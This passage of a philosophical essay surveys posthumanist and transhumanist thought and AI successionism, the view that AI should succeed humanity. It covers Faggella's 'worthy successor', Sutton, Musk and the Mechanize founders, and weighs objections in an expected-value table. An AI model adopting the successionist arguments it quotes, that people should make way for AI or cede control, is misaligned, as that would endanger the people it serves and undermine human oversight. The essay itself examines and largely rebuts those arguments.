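A faster link might not help much either. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the Caltech neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister collected measurements of typing, speech, video games and feats of memory. They estimated that people do all of these at around 10 bits per second, although the senses take in roughly a billion. If they are right, the limit is mostly how fast people think and decide, and most of a faster link's capacity would go unused.

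If engineers built a perfect link anyway, an AI system that had just done a week's worth of work could send the results to a person's brain at once, but the person would still have to understand them before approving or rejecting anything. Vinge's story of the prisoner whose masters think a million times more slowly applies here, with humans as the masters, because faster messages would not make humans think faster.

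The alternative is to let the machine do the understanding too, as part of the person. Bostrom's conditions for identity then become a practical test of whether a human is in charge. A human arguably is if the person's old desires and memories still govern what the new parts do, but not if the new parts do nearly all the thinking and the original brain merely approves the results, even though the system has a human body. Merging cannot avoid the alignment problem, because the machine parts must still be made to serve the person's aims. It would also be a competitive disadvantage, because a rival machine would not have to wait for a brain. Implants may still be well worth having, for patients now and perhaps for others later, but a faster connection alone would not keep a human in control.

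### A transhumanist changes the target

Hughes was one of the four transhumanists whom Agar criticised in *Humanity's End*, and he disagreed for fifteen years before partly conceding in October 2026. Agar had feared that posthumans would be a class of minds with separate interests and incomprehensible abilities, whose rule would threaten human autonomy even if they meant well. In *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, Hughes (2026) argues that this danger is real, but that the description fits superintelligent machines well and enhanced people poorly. He uses it against successionists, who would welcome AI as humanity's replacement.

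His reason is that enhancement is continuous with technologies people have already adopted without splitting into separate species, such as eyeglasses, vaccines and cochlear implants. A woman who receives a neural prosthesis for dementia, and later a gene therapy that slows her ageing, is "still someone's daughter", and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced people arrive one at a time, through medical systems that democracies can regulate, whereas machine minds, he says, are arriving all at once, serve profit, and are opaque even to their builders. Engineers could also create a far wider range of minds than evolution has produced in mammals, and only some of those minds could live with us on roughly equal terms.

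Hughes therefore proposes a "conservative immigration policy for machines". Democratic governments would decide whether and how AI with a will of its own comes into existence, and would extend legal standing to particular machines as they earned trust. He still holds that personhood depends on qualities such as sentience rather than on species, so a machine could eventually become a citizen. But he does not think that widening the circle of moral concern obliges its present members to let a newcomer kill or rule them.

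This argument is better than Agar's in one respect, because it doesn't depend on a sharp border around the human species. It rests on how much we know about a mind and how much power that mind would have, both of which can change. Hughes's contrast between enhanced humans and AI may be too neat. AI systems have also developed in steps, and they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which might make them less alien than he supposes. Implants that contained AI would also make enhanced humans harder to separate from AI systems.

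Hughes's essay also contains evidence against his optimism about enhanced people. He calls billionaires today's dangerous posthumans and says they already see their interests as separate from everyone else's and are preparing bunkers. Billionaires are also other people's sons and daughters, so if money alone can loosen the ties Hughes relies on, a much longer life and a much better mind might loosen them further. Agar's fear would then apply to some posthumans after all.

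## The claim that people are already posthuman

In *We Are Already Post-Human*, Nathan Gardels (2026) argues that people have already become posthuman. Bostrom and Agar disagreed about whether people should become posthuman, but both assumed that nobody had done so yet. Gardels, who edits the magazine *Noema*, took the idea from an interview with the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles.

Following Hayles, Gardels says that the dominant picture of a human being is still the Enlightenment's separate, self-governing individual with a rational free will. Hayles thinks this picture was never true. People cannot live without their gut bacteria, for example, and their surroundings shape what they notice and decide. She thinks the picture is even less true now that people live in symbiosis with chips, routers and other computing devices. If all of these failed, nobody could transport food, fly aircraft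 or run the stock market. The devices also process the information that people act on, so humans and machines make many decisions together. Gardels concludes that people are already post-human because they are inseparable from computers in what Hayles calls an "integrated cognitive framework".

None of this makes anyone posthuman in Bostrom's sense. Gardels mostly argues that an old idea of the human was wrong and that technology has made the mistake more obvious. He also makes the stronger claim that our condition puts us part of the way to the Singularity, which he defines as the full fusion of humans and intelligent machines. For Vinge, the Singularity was the arrival of superhuman intelligence, and fusion was only one of four routes to it.

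Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, supports Gardels's stronger claim, saying that "we are already in the Singularity". Kelly means that people and machines are merging gradually, and that we will recognise how much has changed only in hindsight. He also says that the Singularity "is always near" and has no fixed endpoint. It is hard to imagine what observation would count against a Singularity described as both already here and always near.

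Gardels's argument is weakest where it moves from dependence to control. He says that symbiosis "by definition" blurs the line of who or what is in control. But people can depend completely on something that makes no decisions. Cities relied on electricity long before they had computers, and a lasting blackout would have been a catastrophe even then. Where machines do make decisions, the amount of control people keep varies. An airline pilot relies on the autopilot but can switch it off, while someone whose loan application a computer has rejected usually has no such option. Whether humans are in control therefore has to be judged for each system and can't be settled by definition.

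### Haraway, Hayles and Braidotti

The idea that people have already merged with machines goes back at least to Donna Haraway's essay *A Cyborg Manifesto* (1985). A cyborg is part organism and part machine. Haraway, a historian of science trained as a biologist, used it as a political image, not as a forecast of a new species. She argued that the borders between human and animal, organism and machine, and physical and non-physical were breaking down. She welcomed this because people had often appealed to nature to justify the social roles they assigned to women and others, and such appeals lose much of their force if nobody is purely natural.

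Hayles was more suspicious of machines in *How We Became Posthuman* (1999). She traced how researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came to treat information as separable from any body. That assumption makes it seem possible to upload a mind to a computer, which Hayles rejects. Her later work concerns cognition, which she defines in *The end of being human* as the ability to sense information from the environment, interpret it and act. A system can do this without being conscious, so she counts both bacteria and computers as cognitive. In *When We Became Posthuman*, Damiani introduces Hayles's 2025 book, *Bacteria to AI*, as an attempt to cover the cognitive capacities of all life forms.

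Hayles calls a working combination of people and machines a "cognitive assemblage". One of her examples, from *Unthought* (2017), is the traffic control centre in Los Angeles. Sensors in the road detect cars, software adjusts the signals, drivers respond, and engineers step in when something unusual happens. No one person decides how the traffic flows. This is a good description, and it explains how computers add to older technology such as the power grid by interpreting information as well as carrying it. But it doesn't show that the engineers have lost control, since they wrote the software's goals and can change them.

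In *Alignment Is Not Enough*, Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) summarise the philosopher Rosi Braidotti's view of the person: people become who they are through interactions with human, nonhuman and technological others. On this view, no finished self exists before those relations. Braidotti also stresses that "the human" has never included everyone. Women, colonised peoples and others were told for centuries that they were not fully rational or not fully human, so they have less reason to mourn the concept. Her motto is that "we" are in this together, but during the Covid-19 pandemic she added that we are not one and the same.

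### Why critical posthumanists reject a successor species

The literary theorist Stefan Herbrechter thinks most popular talk about posthumans misreads the word. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, he divides "posthumanism" in two ways. "Posthuman-ism" would be talk about a being that comes after humans, while "post-humanism" is an attempt to think after humanism, the tradition that made humans exceptional. Herbrechter takes the second approach, and says the belief in humans becoming posthuman through technology is really transhumanism.

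He also argues that people have never agreed on what being human means, and that nobody knows when our ancestors became human, so there is no clear starting point from which to measure a departure. He sees posthuman figures such as cyborgs and androids as projections of human fears and desires. He wants to examine the desire to become more than human, which he thinks is very old, rather than fulfil it.

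The claim that people are already posthuman is a useful warning against treating "humanity" and "its successor" as clearly separate groups, but it doesn't show that no successor can arrive. Biologists can't name the day when one species became another, yet species do replace each other. If machines came to run the economy and people could no longer stop them, it would make little practical difference that philosophers had never agreed on a definition of the human.

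Herbrechter also criticizes his own school, and one of his criticisms applies to Gardels. Many critical posthumanists say that technology, through tools and language, made us human in the first place. Herbrechter calls this "a bit of an own goal", because a transhumanist can agree and then ask why anyone should resist the next technology. He also thinks his colleagues go too far in dissolving the individual. However entangled a body is with others, it must be partly separate from them to have experiences of its own. This matters for the claim that we are already posthuman, because even if my mind depends on my phone, I am still the one who has a serious problem when the phone fails.

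### What follows for AI, and what doesn't

Pasandi and Pasandi make the most direct attempt to turn these ideas into AI policy. They argue that regulators treat every interaction with an AI system as tool use, even though many people form lasting attachments to chatbots. Two of their cases involve harm to users. In 2023 the company behind the companion app Replika changed its chatbots' personalities without asking users, and a Harvard Business School study found that users' mental health got worse as a result. In 2024 a family sued Character.ai after the death of a fourteen-year-old who had spent long periods talking to its chatbots. Pasandi and Pasandi propose that companies carry out "relational impact assessments", which would examine the bonds a product creates as well as its accuracy or fairness.

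That proposal is sensible, and adopting it doesn't require settling what a human is. A second proposal, to give AI systems graduated moral consideration according to their relations with people, has much less support. The harms in these two cases happened to humans. Pasandi and Pasandi also cite an experiment with 1,163 participants, in which an AI system's emotional expression was one of four features that made people more inclined to give it moral consideration. They take this as support for judging AI by relations rather than by proof of consciousness. But companies can design a chatbot to express emotion. If such cues conferred moral standing, a company could design a chatbot to have it, and might then invoke the chatbot's interests against users who had become attached to it.

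Braidotti's concern with exclusion also suggests asking whom a developer has in mind when it promises to benefit "humanity". In a well-known 2018 study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph and found error rates of up to 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men. An ordinary humanist would also object, on the ground that everyone deserves equal treatment. Critical posthumanists further suspect that such failures will recur, because people keep mistaking one kind of human for the standard.

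Herbrechter thinks particular people can still be to blame when humans and machines decide together. If AI escapes human control, he thinks, it will be because "certain people, corporations and institutions" wanted machines with a life of their own and pushed the technology that way. He therefore wants people to resist technological determinism and to build AI that assists humans instead of replacing them. He calls his attitude technosceptical, not technophobic. His opinion that AI is still "pretty 'stupid'" in many respects looks dated now that AI does much of the work in AI research, but his point about responsibility doesn't depend on that opinion.

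These ideas leave open whether anyone should build superintelligence. Herbrechter acknowledges that critical posthumanism does not translate straightforwardly into a political programme. People who accept that humans are entangled with technology may conclude that merging with AI is the natural next step, or that a reckless new machine could tear apart everything it is entangled with. Herbrechter writes that AI "could spell our end or our best chance of some form of survival". If people have always been entangled with technology, that was equally true of the plough and the printing press, so it does not explain what is special about superintelligence or settle whether to build it.

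### Vallor's humanist reply

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, thinks people should defend the human instead of announcing its end. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, Vallor (2024) recounts asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, at a machine learning conference in September 2023, why he kept warning about "superhuman" AI. She asked how a system without empathy, conscious self-reflection or moral intelligence could become superhuman "merely by being a faster problem-solver". She argues that being human involves much more than solving problems, so anyone who calls such a machine superhuman has already reduced people to the tasks they perform. In an interview with New Humanist (2024), she described AI systems as mathematical mirrors of our minds, not minds of their own.

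She is right that this reduction happens. For instance, the definition of artificial general intelligence in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey covers only useful desk tasks and what they cost. That is a reasonable way to forecast effects on jobs, but a strange way to describe a person. A chatbot that answers a child's questions faster than a parent does is not therefore better at parenting.

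Safety, though, often depends on task performance. A system that finds weaknesses in software faster than anyone can repair them is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. Vallor agrees that powerful and unpredictable AI in infrastructure and defence is a danger governments urgently need to address, so Bengio could drop the word "superhuman" and keep nearly all of his warning. Her argument bears more on whether a post-human era would be good than on whether one is coming. If the machines are "dark inside", as she puts it, a world of only machines would have no one in it to enjoy anything. Her confidence that they are dark inside was reasonable for the systems of 2024 but may not be for later ones. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a 2023 assessment in which neuroscientists, philosophers and AI researchers found that no AI system of the time met the indicators of consciousness they had drawn from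 leading theories, but that future systems plausibly could.

Vallor and Hayles disagree less than they seem to. Hayles can say that a chatbot has cognition because she does not think cognition requires consciousness. Vallor thinks a mind does require it, so she can deny that a chatbot has one. Vallor also has little nostalgia for the Enlightenment individual. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she concedes that humanists used to deny feelings, intelligence and moral standing to other living things. But she opposes going from that admission to contempt for humans. She regards that contempt, which some people now present as enlightenment, as a symptom of a lonely and fragmented society.

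### Kirsch, Becker and the false symmetry

In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the poet and critic Adam Kirsch sees contempt for humanity in two groups: "Anthropocene antihumanists", who think the Earth would be better off without people, and transhumanists, who hope that people will give way to something better. In The New Atlantis' *Humanity Does Not Strike Back*, the political scientist Charles Rubin summarises Kirsch's thesis as a convergence between the two groups, which Kirsch considers "a spiritual development of the first order". Critical posthumanists don't belong in either group. Herbrechter wants to stop treating humans as the centre of everything, but says it would be a mistake for his school to be against humans.

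The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *The penalty of Adams* (2026) that the symmetry is false. He argues that Kirsch misunderstands evolution, since new forms need not wipe out old ones. When more complex cells evolved, bacteria survived and found new places to live. Posthumans could likewise exist alongside people like us. Ćirković adds that extinction ends all further choice, whereas enhancement doesn't. He pictures the three positions as a triangle in which ordinary humanism and transhumanism are close together and antihumanism is far from both.

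He is right that nothing in evolution makes our extinction necessary, and that wanting better people is different from wanting no people. But his examples are selective. Several other human species, including the Neanderthals, were alive when *Homo sapiens* began to spread across the world, and all are now extinct. Survival is also a low standard. Lizards have done well in the age of mammals, but they have no control over what happens to the forests they live in.

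Ćirković also accepts that transhumanism might eventually lead to a world without beings of our form, provided that our values survive. Kirsch could answer that this is what worried him. They disagree mainly about whether humanity would still exist if only its values survived, and less about evolution.

Ćirković thinks the only real alternatives are antihumanism and transhumanism, with no stable middle way between them. He reasonably asks whether people who wanted to stay as they are would have to ban advanced AI research, and how they would deal with a fanatic armed with weapons of mass destruction. However, he defines transhumanism as any thought or action that assumes knowledge can improve the human condition. That definition covers vaccination and public schools, and it makes almost everyone a transhumanist, probably including Vallor. But agreeing that people can improve their condition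 does not commit anyone to radical enhancement or superintelligence.

Ćirković is much harsher about the science journalist Adam Becker, whose *More Everything Forever* (2025) attacks both Silicon Valley's plans for AI and space and the study of existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival). He accuses Becker of contradicting himself by dismissing superintelligent AI as a fantasy while demanding heavy regulation to prevent it. The charge is fair if Becker wants rules only to stop a machine he thinks is impossible. But a person can consistently expect a project to fail and still want to regulate it because of the money it consumes and the power it gives its owners, much as governments prosecute people who sell fake cures.

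Becker also writes that most of humanity's greatest problems are "social problems, requiring social solutions". Ćirković responds by counting social solutions as technology, citing the novelist Ursula Le Guin's description of technology as "the active human interface with the material world". This broadens the meaning of "technology" but doesn't answer Becker, who could reply that courts and tax systems are then the technologies that most need work. Becker is weaker on what people should aim for instead, and writes "I don't know" when he asks himself what should replace the dream of an immortal future in space.

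## The proposal to build a worthy successor to humanity

Kirsch worried about people who hope that humanity will give way to something better. Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI market research firm Emerj and hosts a podcast called *The Trajectory*, hopes for this, provided the successor deserves to take humanity's place. His view is a form of successionism, which holds that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. Unlike Bostrom's posthumans, who were mostly people who had changed a great deal, Faggella's successor need never have been a person.

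### What would make a successor worthy

In his essay *A Worthy Successor*, Faggella describes a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, determine the future of life. He looks for two traits in particular, consciousness and autopoiesis. Consciousness matters because a machine that experiences nothing has no life that could go well or badly. Autopoiesis is a term from biology for the way living things make and maintain themselves, and Faggella uses it to mean the ability to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience.

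Faggella calls the full set of such powers, including eyesight, memory and language, "potentia", a word he takes from the philosopher Spinoza. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, describes it as "the spark of life", which makes it sound more mystical than it is. Faggella thinks that evolution has been adding to these powers for billions of years, that a person has far more of them than a sea snail does, and that it would be odd if everything worth having were already within our reach.

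It makes sense to require both consciousness and endless inventiveness. An unconscious machine could spread through the galaxy without anyone enjoying it, and a conscious mind that never developed might spend a billion years in the same mild contentment. But a tyrant could have both traits too. Faggella's definition excludes a tyrant because nobody would gladly prefer one, but this makes the definition depend mostly on the words "gladly prefer", and an engineer can't work out from those words what to build.

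Although Faggella wants humanity to build a worthy successor, he calls the present race between companies reckless and has long argued that governments should coordinate instead of competing. The London Futurists podcast episode *The Political Singularity* describes his three-by-three grid, which separates the future a person wants from the methods they would accept. The futures range from keeping humans much as they are, through enhancing them, to creating minds beyond them. The methods range from tight control to open competition. Someone can therefore want both a successor and strict international rules, which is roughly Faggella's position. He also expects a "political singularity", when the public realises that whether to create an AI with godlike powers matters more than any other political question.

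In June 2025 he held a symposium on the idea for about 100 guests in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). *Wired* reported at the time that the writer Ginevra Lily Davis told the guests it might be impossible to translate human values into AI. Davis proposed "cosmic alignment" instead, meaning AI that looks for more universal values that people have not yet discovered. If a successor held such values, people checking it before handing over control of the world may not be able to tell a moral discovery from a malfunction, much as the dog in Vinge's essay would struggle to judge a human insight.

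### Moravec, Sutton and Musk

Faggella's idea has a long history among people who build machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1987 that machines would grow into something "in whom we can take pride when they refer to themselves as our descendants". Wright (*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity*, 2026) quotes this line and argues that such hopes became almost a religion among powerful people in the technology industry. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec expected humans to benefit from the machines' work for a while and then, like aged parents, fade away. He also described how a person might join the machines by letting a robot surgeon replace their brain piece by piece with a computer simulation.

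The computer scientist Richard Sutton took up Moravec's theme in a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*. Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, the method of training a machine by rewarding it, and later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for that work. He thinks AI will eventually succeed humans as the most powerful beings, and that people should prepare for this without fear. He asked why anyone would want to keep greater beings subordinate.

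Moravec and Sutton both rely on a comparison between advanced machines and children. The comparison is comforting because most parents hope their children will go further than they did. But children usually inherit after their parents die of unrelated causes, and a child who hastened a parent's death would not be a worthy successor. The comparison is a good argument for being generous to machines that turn out to be conscious, but a much weaker argument for humanity dying out to make room for them.

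Elon Musk has moved closer to the idea over time. In 2014, he posted that he hoped people were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then passes control to the main system. In 2015, Google's co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of "speciesism" because he did not want digital minds to take over. On October 5, 2026, Musk used the bootloader comparison again, writing that "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" would be "propagating super intelligence to the stars" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this terrifying and took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines.

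Musk did not literally say that. He described what would count as success for humanity if humanity is a bootloader, and did not mention what happens to people afterwards. Still, a bootloader's only purpose is to start the main system, so Marcus had some reason to be alarmed. In 2014, Musk hoped humanity would not be a bootloader, but he now describes that outcome as a great success.

### The symposium in New York

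Faggella held another symposium in September 2025, at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition of naming only the keynote speakers, and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Faggella told the audience that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame that humanity carries, and asked whether we are the best carrier. If AI could spread the flame much further and experience bliss we could never dream of, he asked, why shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly.

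Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed from the stage. He said he wanted AI to be a tool that lets humans flourish and insisted that this option was available. Faggella called him brave and said he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him. Faggella was making a friendly joke, but he was also conceding that Carson would have been in the majority nearly everywhere else.

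The guests also disagreed with one another. Over drinks afterwards, some told Samuel that they were transhumanists who wanted to preserve a version of humanity through longer lives, better minds and eventually uploading. A biologist wanted AI to work out how to merge with people and then to control its own evolution, and thought that only a select group of people would survive the change. A researcher from one of the major AI companies was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because AI had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would, in a sense, live on.

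His reasoning is hard to reconcile with Faggella's. A library also preserves human writing, but few people would think it could make up for the loss of its readers. If consciousness is what matters, as the image of the flame suggests, then the machine has to experience something, and training it on human text does not establish that it does.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit suggests why some people come to accept humanity being replaced by AI. People who work on AI want to think they are doing good, but many also believe the technology could kill everyone. Most ease this tension by deciding that it is better for responsible people to build it, or that the risk is not so high, while a few decide that replacement would be no great loss. This could explain why a researcher would welcome replacement, but it doesn't show that he is wrong. People can be drawn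 to a true belief because it makes their lives easier, and the belief that humans are irreplaceable is comforting too.

Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view. The guest list included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape American AI policy. Samuel also points to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon founded in 2022 to speed up AI as much as possible. Verdon has written that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints".

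This is better evidence that influential people are interested in successionism than that they believe it. Carson and Samuel also attended, so attendance doesn't imply belief. Andreessen's manifesto, as Wright describes it, imagines humanity as the master of the cosmos, which is nearly the opposite of being replaced. But a view with little support can still matter if some of its supporters are among the few people who decide what the largest AI systems will be like.

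### Three steps to stepping aside

The argument behind the flame and the torch has three steps. A life is valuable because of its capacities, above all the capacity for experience, regardless of its species. AI could have more of those capacities than people do. Therefore, people should make way for it.

Much of the first step is plausible. If a machine could suffer, hurting it for fun would be wrong, whatever it was made of. Bostrom and Hughes both think that moral standing depends on qualities such as sentience, and neither concludes that people should disappear. The argument also depends on the claim that a being with more of these qualities matters more. Most people do not apply that rule among humans. A doctor who can save only one of two patients does not choose the more intelligent one, or the one who enjoys music more deeply.

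In *Superhuman Moral Standing*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers the further claim that some being might one day have a higher moral status than humans, just as most people think a human matters more than a frog. Philosophers often say that humans have "full moral status", which suggests that no higher status is possible. The first route he considers to a higher status is quantitative. Anyone who thinks moral status stops at the human level needs to explain why, and the fact that humans are at that level is not much of an explanation.

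One possible explanation is that full moral status depends on an ability that a being either has or lacks, such as the ability to understand reasons and make claims on others. Frogs lack this ability, while humans have it and a superintelligence would too. Being better at it might bring no extra standing, just as a better lawyer has no more rights than a worse one. Neither this view nor the successionist's rival view appears to have been proven.

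Treating value as a quantity with no upper limit also leads to strange conclusions. A reader commenting on *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* remarks that we should be extremely sceptical of any mathematics that assigns a high value to a uniform cloud of gas or a giant random matrix. The reader adds that succession does not have to maximise anything. People might find a particular AI system compassionate, intelligent and poetic, and like the idea of a world with more minds of that kind. This idea is more attractive, but it is a better reason to create more such minds than to get rid of anyone else.

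The second step depends on whether AI is or could be conscious. *Martin Rees*, from Faggella's podcast The Trajectory, presents the British cosmologist's view that we should step aside if the machines are conscious. Vallor thinks they are not, but there is no accepted test for consciousness. Asking the machine does not help much, because it has learned from human descriptions of pain and joy and could produce a convincing one whether or not it felt anything. A developer can also train a system to claim or deny having experiences.

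Even if AI is conscious and its life is better than ours, it doesn't follow that people should make way for it. Enjoying your house more than you do wouldn't give your neighbors a right to it. Shapiro, who says he once believed in replacement, calls the move from "superior" to "must take over the cosmos" a "non sequitur from hell". Samuel raises the related objection that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. A successionist can answer that a conscious successor would be someone too, and its life would be valuable to it. That seems right, but the fact that both value their own lives gives neither a reason to disappear.

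Another objection concerns consent. Faggella defines a worthy successor by what "you" would gladly prefer, but the choice would affect about eight billion people and could kill them. Successionists would have a case if everyone freely decided to have no more children and leave the Earth to machines, but a few people who made that decision for the rest would be taking lives and futures that did not belong to them. A successor that accepted the world on those terms would be unlikely to be morally superior to humans.

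Olle Häggström, a Swedish statistician who has written about successionists, helped write an early version of *Epistle to the Successor*, a letter asking a future AI not to replace us. The letter offers reasons why sparing us might be in the AI's own interest, but acknowledges that nobody can predict what the AI will want or which other powerful agents it will face. Appealing to self-interest is sensible because an AI that already cared about people would need little persuasion to spare them.

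### Which side are you on?

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of partiality to humans in his essay *The Human Prejudice*, published posthumously in 2006. He rejected the comparison between speciesism and racism because racists usually justify their views with false claims about the people they despise, whereas someone who helps a stranger because "it's a human being" makes no false claim. That person also need not think that humans are important to the universe. Williams thought that the universe has no point of view from which anything is important, and that our values start from the fact that humans matter to humans.

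Williams tested this by imagining aliens who arrive on Earth, wiser and more benevolent than we are, and conclude after a fair study that the world would be better without us. Some humans might find the reasoning impressive and side with the aliens. Williams thought the right question to ask these people would be which side they were on. Faggella's audience in New York was in almost the same situation, except that the superior beings were AIs that did not yet exist and that some of the guests were building.

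Peter Singer, who made the word "speciesism" famous, replied to Williams that people in wars and ethnic conflicts have always asked which side you are on, often to stop anyone from thinking. The objection is serious if Williams means that loyalty can justify any act. Being on the human side would not justify torturing conscious machines. But refusing to be replaced is much more modest. A person may defend their own life against someone whose life is better without claiming to be superior. Partiality therefore looks stronger as a reason to decline replacement than as a reason to dominate whatever we create.

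### What it is worth to find out first

Even someone who rejects partiality toward humanity and cares only about total value should hesitate to replace it with a successor. Suppose that humanity's future is worth 1, and that a successor would be worth 10 if it is conscious and 0 if it is not. If the probability that it is conscious is 0.2, replacing humanity now has an expected value of 0.2 × 10, or 2, compared with 1 for keeping humanity. Replacement therefore seems better, even though it would most likely leave a world in which nobody feels anything.

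Another option is to find out first whether the successor is conscious. If it is, it takes over and the score is 10; if not, humanity continues and the score is 1. The expected score is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.8. Replacing humanity now is better only if waiting would lower the expected score by more than 0.8.

| Choice | If AI is conscious (probability 0.2) | If it is not (probability 0.8) | Expected score |
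|---|---|---|---|
| Keep humanity only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Replace humanity now | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Find out, then decide | 10 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Keep humanity and create the AI | 11 | 1 | 3 |

The 0.8 is the option value of waiting, which is the value of keeping a choice open until you know more. It comes entirely from the cases in which replacement would have been a mistake. Replacing humanity by mistake is much worse than waiting by mistake, because extinction is permanent and a decision to wait can be changed later.

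During the wait, people might destroy themselves, as Good feared, or someone might build an unworthy AI that takes over first. Finding out first would still be the better choice if the chance of losing everything during the wait were below about 29 percent. But if a conscious successor were worth 1,000 instead of 10, replacing now would score 200 and finding out first 200.8, so a risk of just 0.4 percent would be enough to make replacing now the better choice. Very large claims about a successor's value therefore tend to make people impatient, and they make the result depend almost entirely on a number that nobody can measure.

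Delay matters less than the risk of failure. Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that even for someone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives as soon as possible, reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. A century spent on the science of consciousness would be a short delay by comparison.

The calculation also assumes a perfect test. If the test is wrong one time in ten, whether or not the AI is conscious, finding out first still scores 2.54. The advantage disappears at an error rate of about 31 percent. Since no accepted test exists today, the more natural conclusion is that research on consciousness should come before any irreversible decision, though a successionist could say that waiting for a test is pointless. Faggella, who doesn't want to rush, could agree that the research should come first.

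The last row of the table is the strongest objection to replacing humanity. If humanity and a conscious AI can both exist, creating the AI without removing humanity scores 3, more than any other choice, and requires no test. Faggella's torch metaphor hides this possibility, although one torch can light another without going out. The argument for replacement works only if the two cannot share the universe, or if people would take up resources that the successor could use better. One planet is a tiny share of the resources available at cosmic scales. In The Trajectory's *Joe Carlsmith*, another guest in Faggella's series describes the successor as a wiser civilisation that includes AI, which does not obviously require replacing anyone.

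None of these scores includes what people would lose by having the decision forced on them. Counting that loss would lower the score for replacing humanity now, and a loss of more than 1 would make replacement worse than keeping humanity. *Why I am not a successionist* grants that a worthy AI would be worth trying to build if humanity were almost certain to die out anyway. Faggella's proposal is most persuasive in that situation.

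### Torres and the transhumanists

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks the attention to successionists misses the larger danger. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) criticizes a group of ideologies that Torres calls TESCREAL, an acronym in which the T stands for transhumanism and the L for longtermism. Torres treats them as the dominant worldview of Silicon Valley. Torres argues that many people who hold this worldview reject successionism but still want posthumans to supersede our species. They want these posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves.

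Torres cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as one example. Altman doesn't appear to be a successionist, but he has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and he has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for later uploading. Torres also cites Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for writing that digital copies of human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", though Amodei adds that this carries risks.

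Torres divides the programme into two parts: creating or becoming posthumans, and letting them replace everyone else. Some people want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, but Torres considers this hopelessly implausible. Torres sees no reason to expect ordinary people to last in a world run by posthumans, because they would be useless to the posthumans and would go on consuming resources.

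A transhumanist can answer that becoming something is different from being replaced by it. *Why I am not a successionist* illustrates the distinction by contrasting our evolution from apes with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas grow clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. On Bostrom's gradual path, each person chooses to become posthuman and survives the change. If everyone eventually made that choice, *Homo sapiens* might come to an end without any victims. Torres uses "pro-extinctionism" for both this outcome and the llamas' takeover, which obscures the difference that matters most to the people concerned.

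The transhumanist can also deny that useless people are doomed. Societies support many people who produce nothing, and Shapiro notes that humans, for all their faults, try to preserve other forms of life. This part of the answer is weaker, because people have also wiped out many species unintentionally by taking their land. Whether posthumans spared us would depend on their values and on how much power we had kept, and a transhumanist who merely hopes they would spare us has not answered Torres's objection.

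Torres is more convincing about what might happen than about what people want. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say in public that our species should die out, and infers the danger from the likely result of posthuman rule. But people can want something without wanting its consequences, or can believe, perhaps wrongly, that good laws would prevent them. The fair question for Altman or Amodei is what would protect people who declined to merge, upload or enhance. Land ownership, voting and other legal rights protect such people today because other humans enforce those rights, so transhumanists who want coexistence have to say who would enforce them under posthuman rule.

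## The argument that the future of AI is already settled

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a San Francisco company that wants to automate every job. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they argue that AI will eventually do virtually all the work people now do, whatever governments or voters want. They think people can speed up or delay full automation but can't prevent it. Faggella and Torres, by contrast, both write as if people could still decide whether machines take their place.

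The Mechanize founders compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, not to a captain steering a ship. They argue that barriers can slow technology, but physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed where it ends up. This is nearly pure technological determinism. Vinge based his certainty on rivalry, whereas the founders also appeal to the history of invention.

### Inventions that came twice

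Inventors often reach the same idea at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the process that still produces the world's aluminium. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed nearly identical telephone designs on the same day, 14 February 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such coincidences were normal in science. Barnett and colleagues infer that an invention follows quickly once its prerequisites exist. They estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

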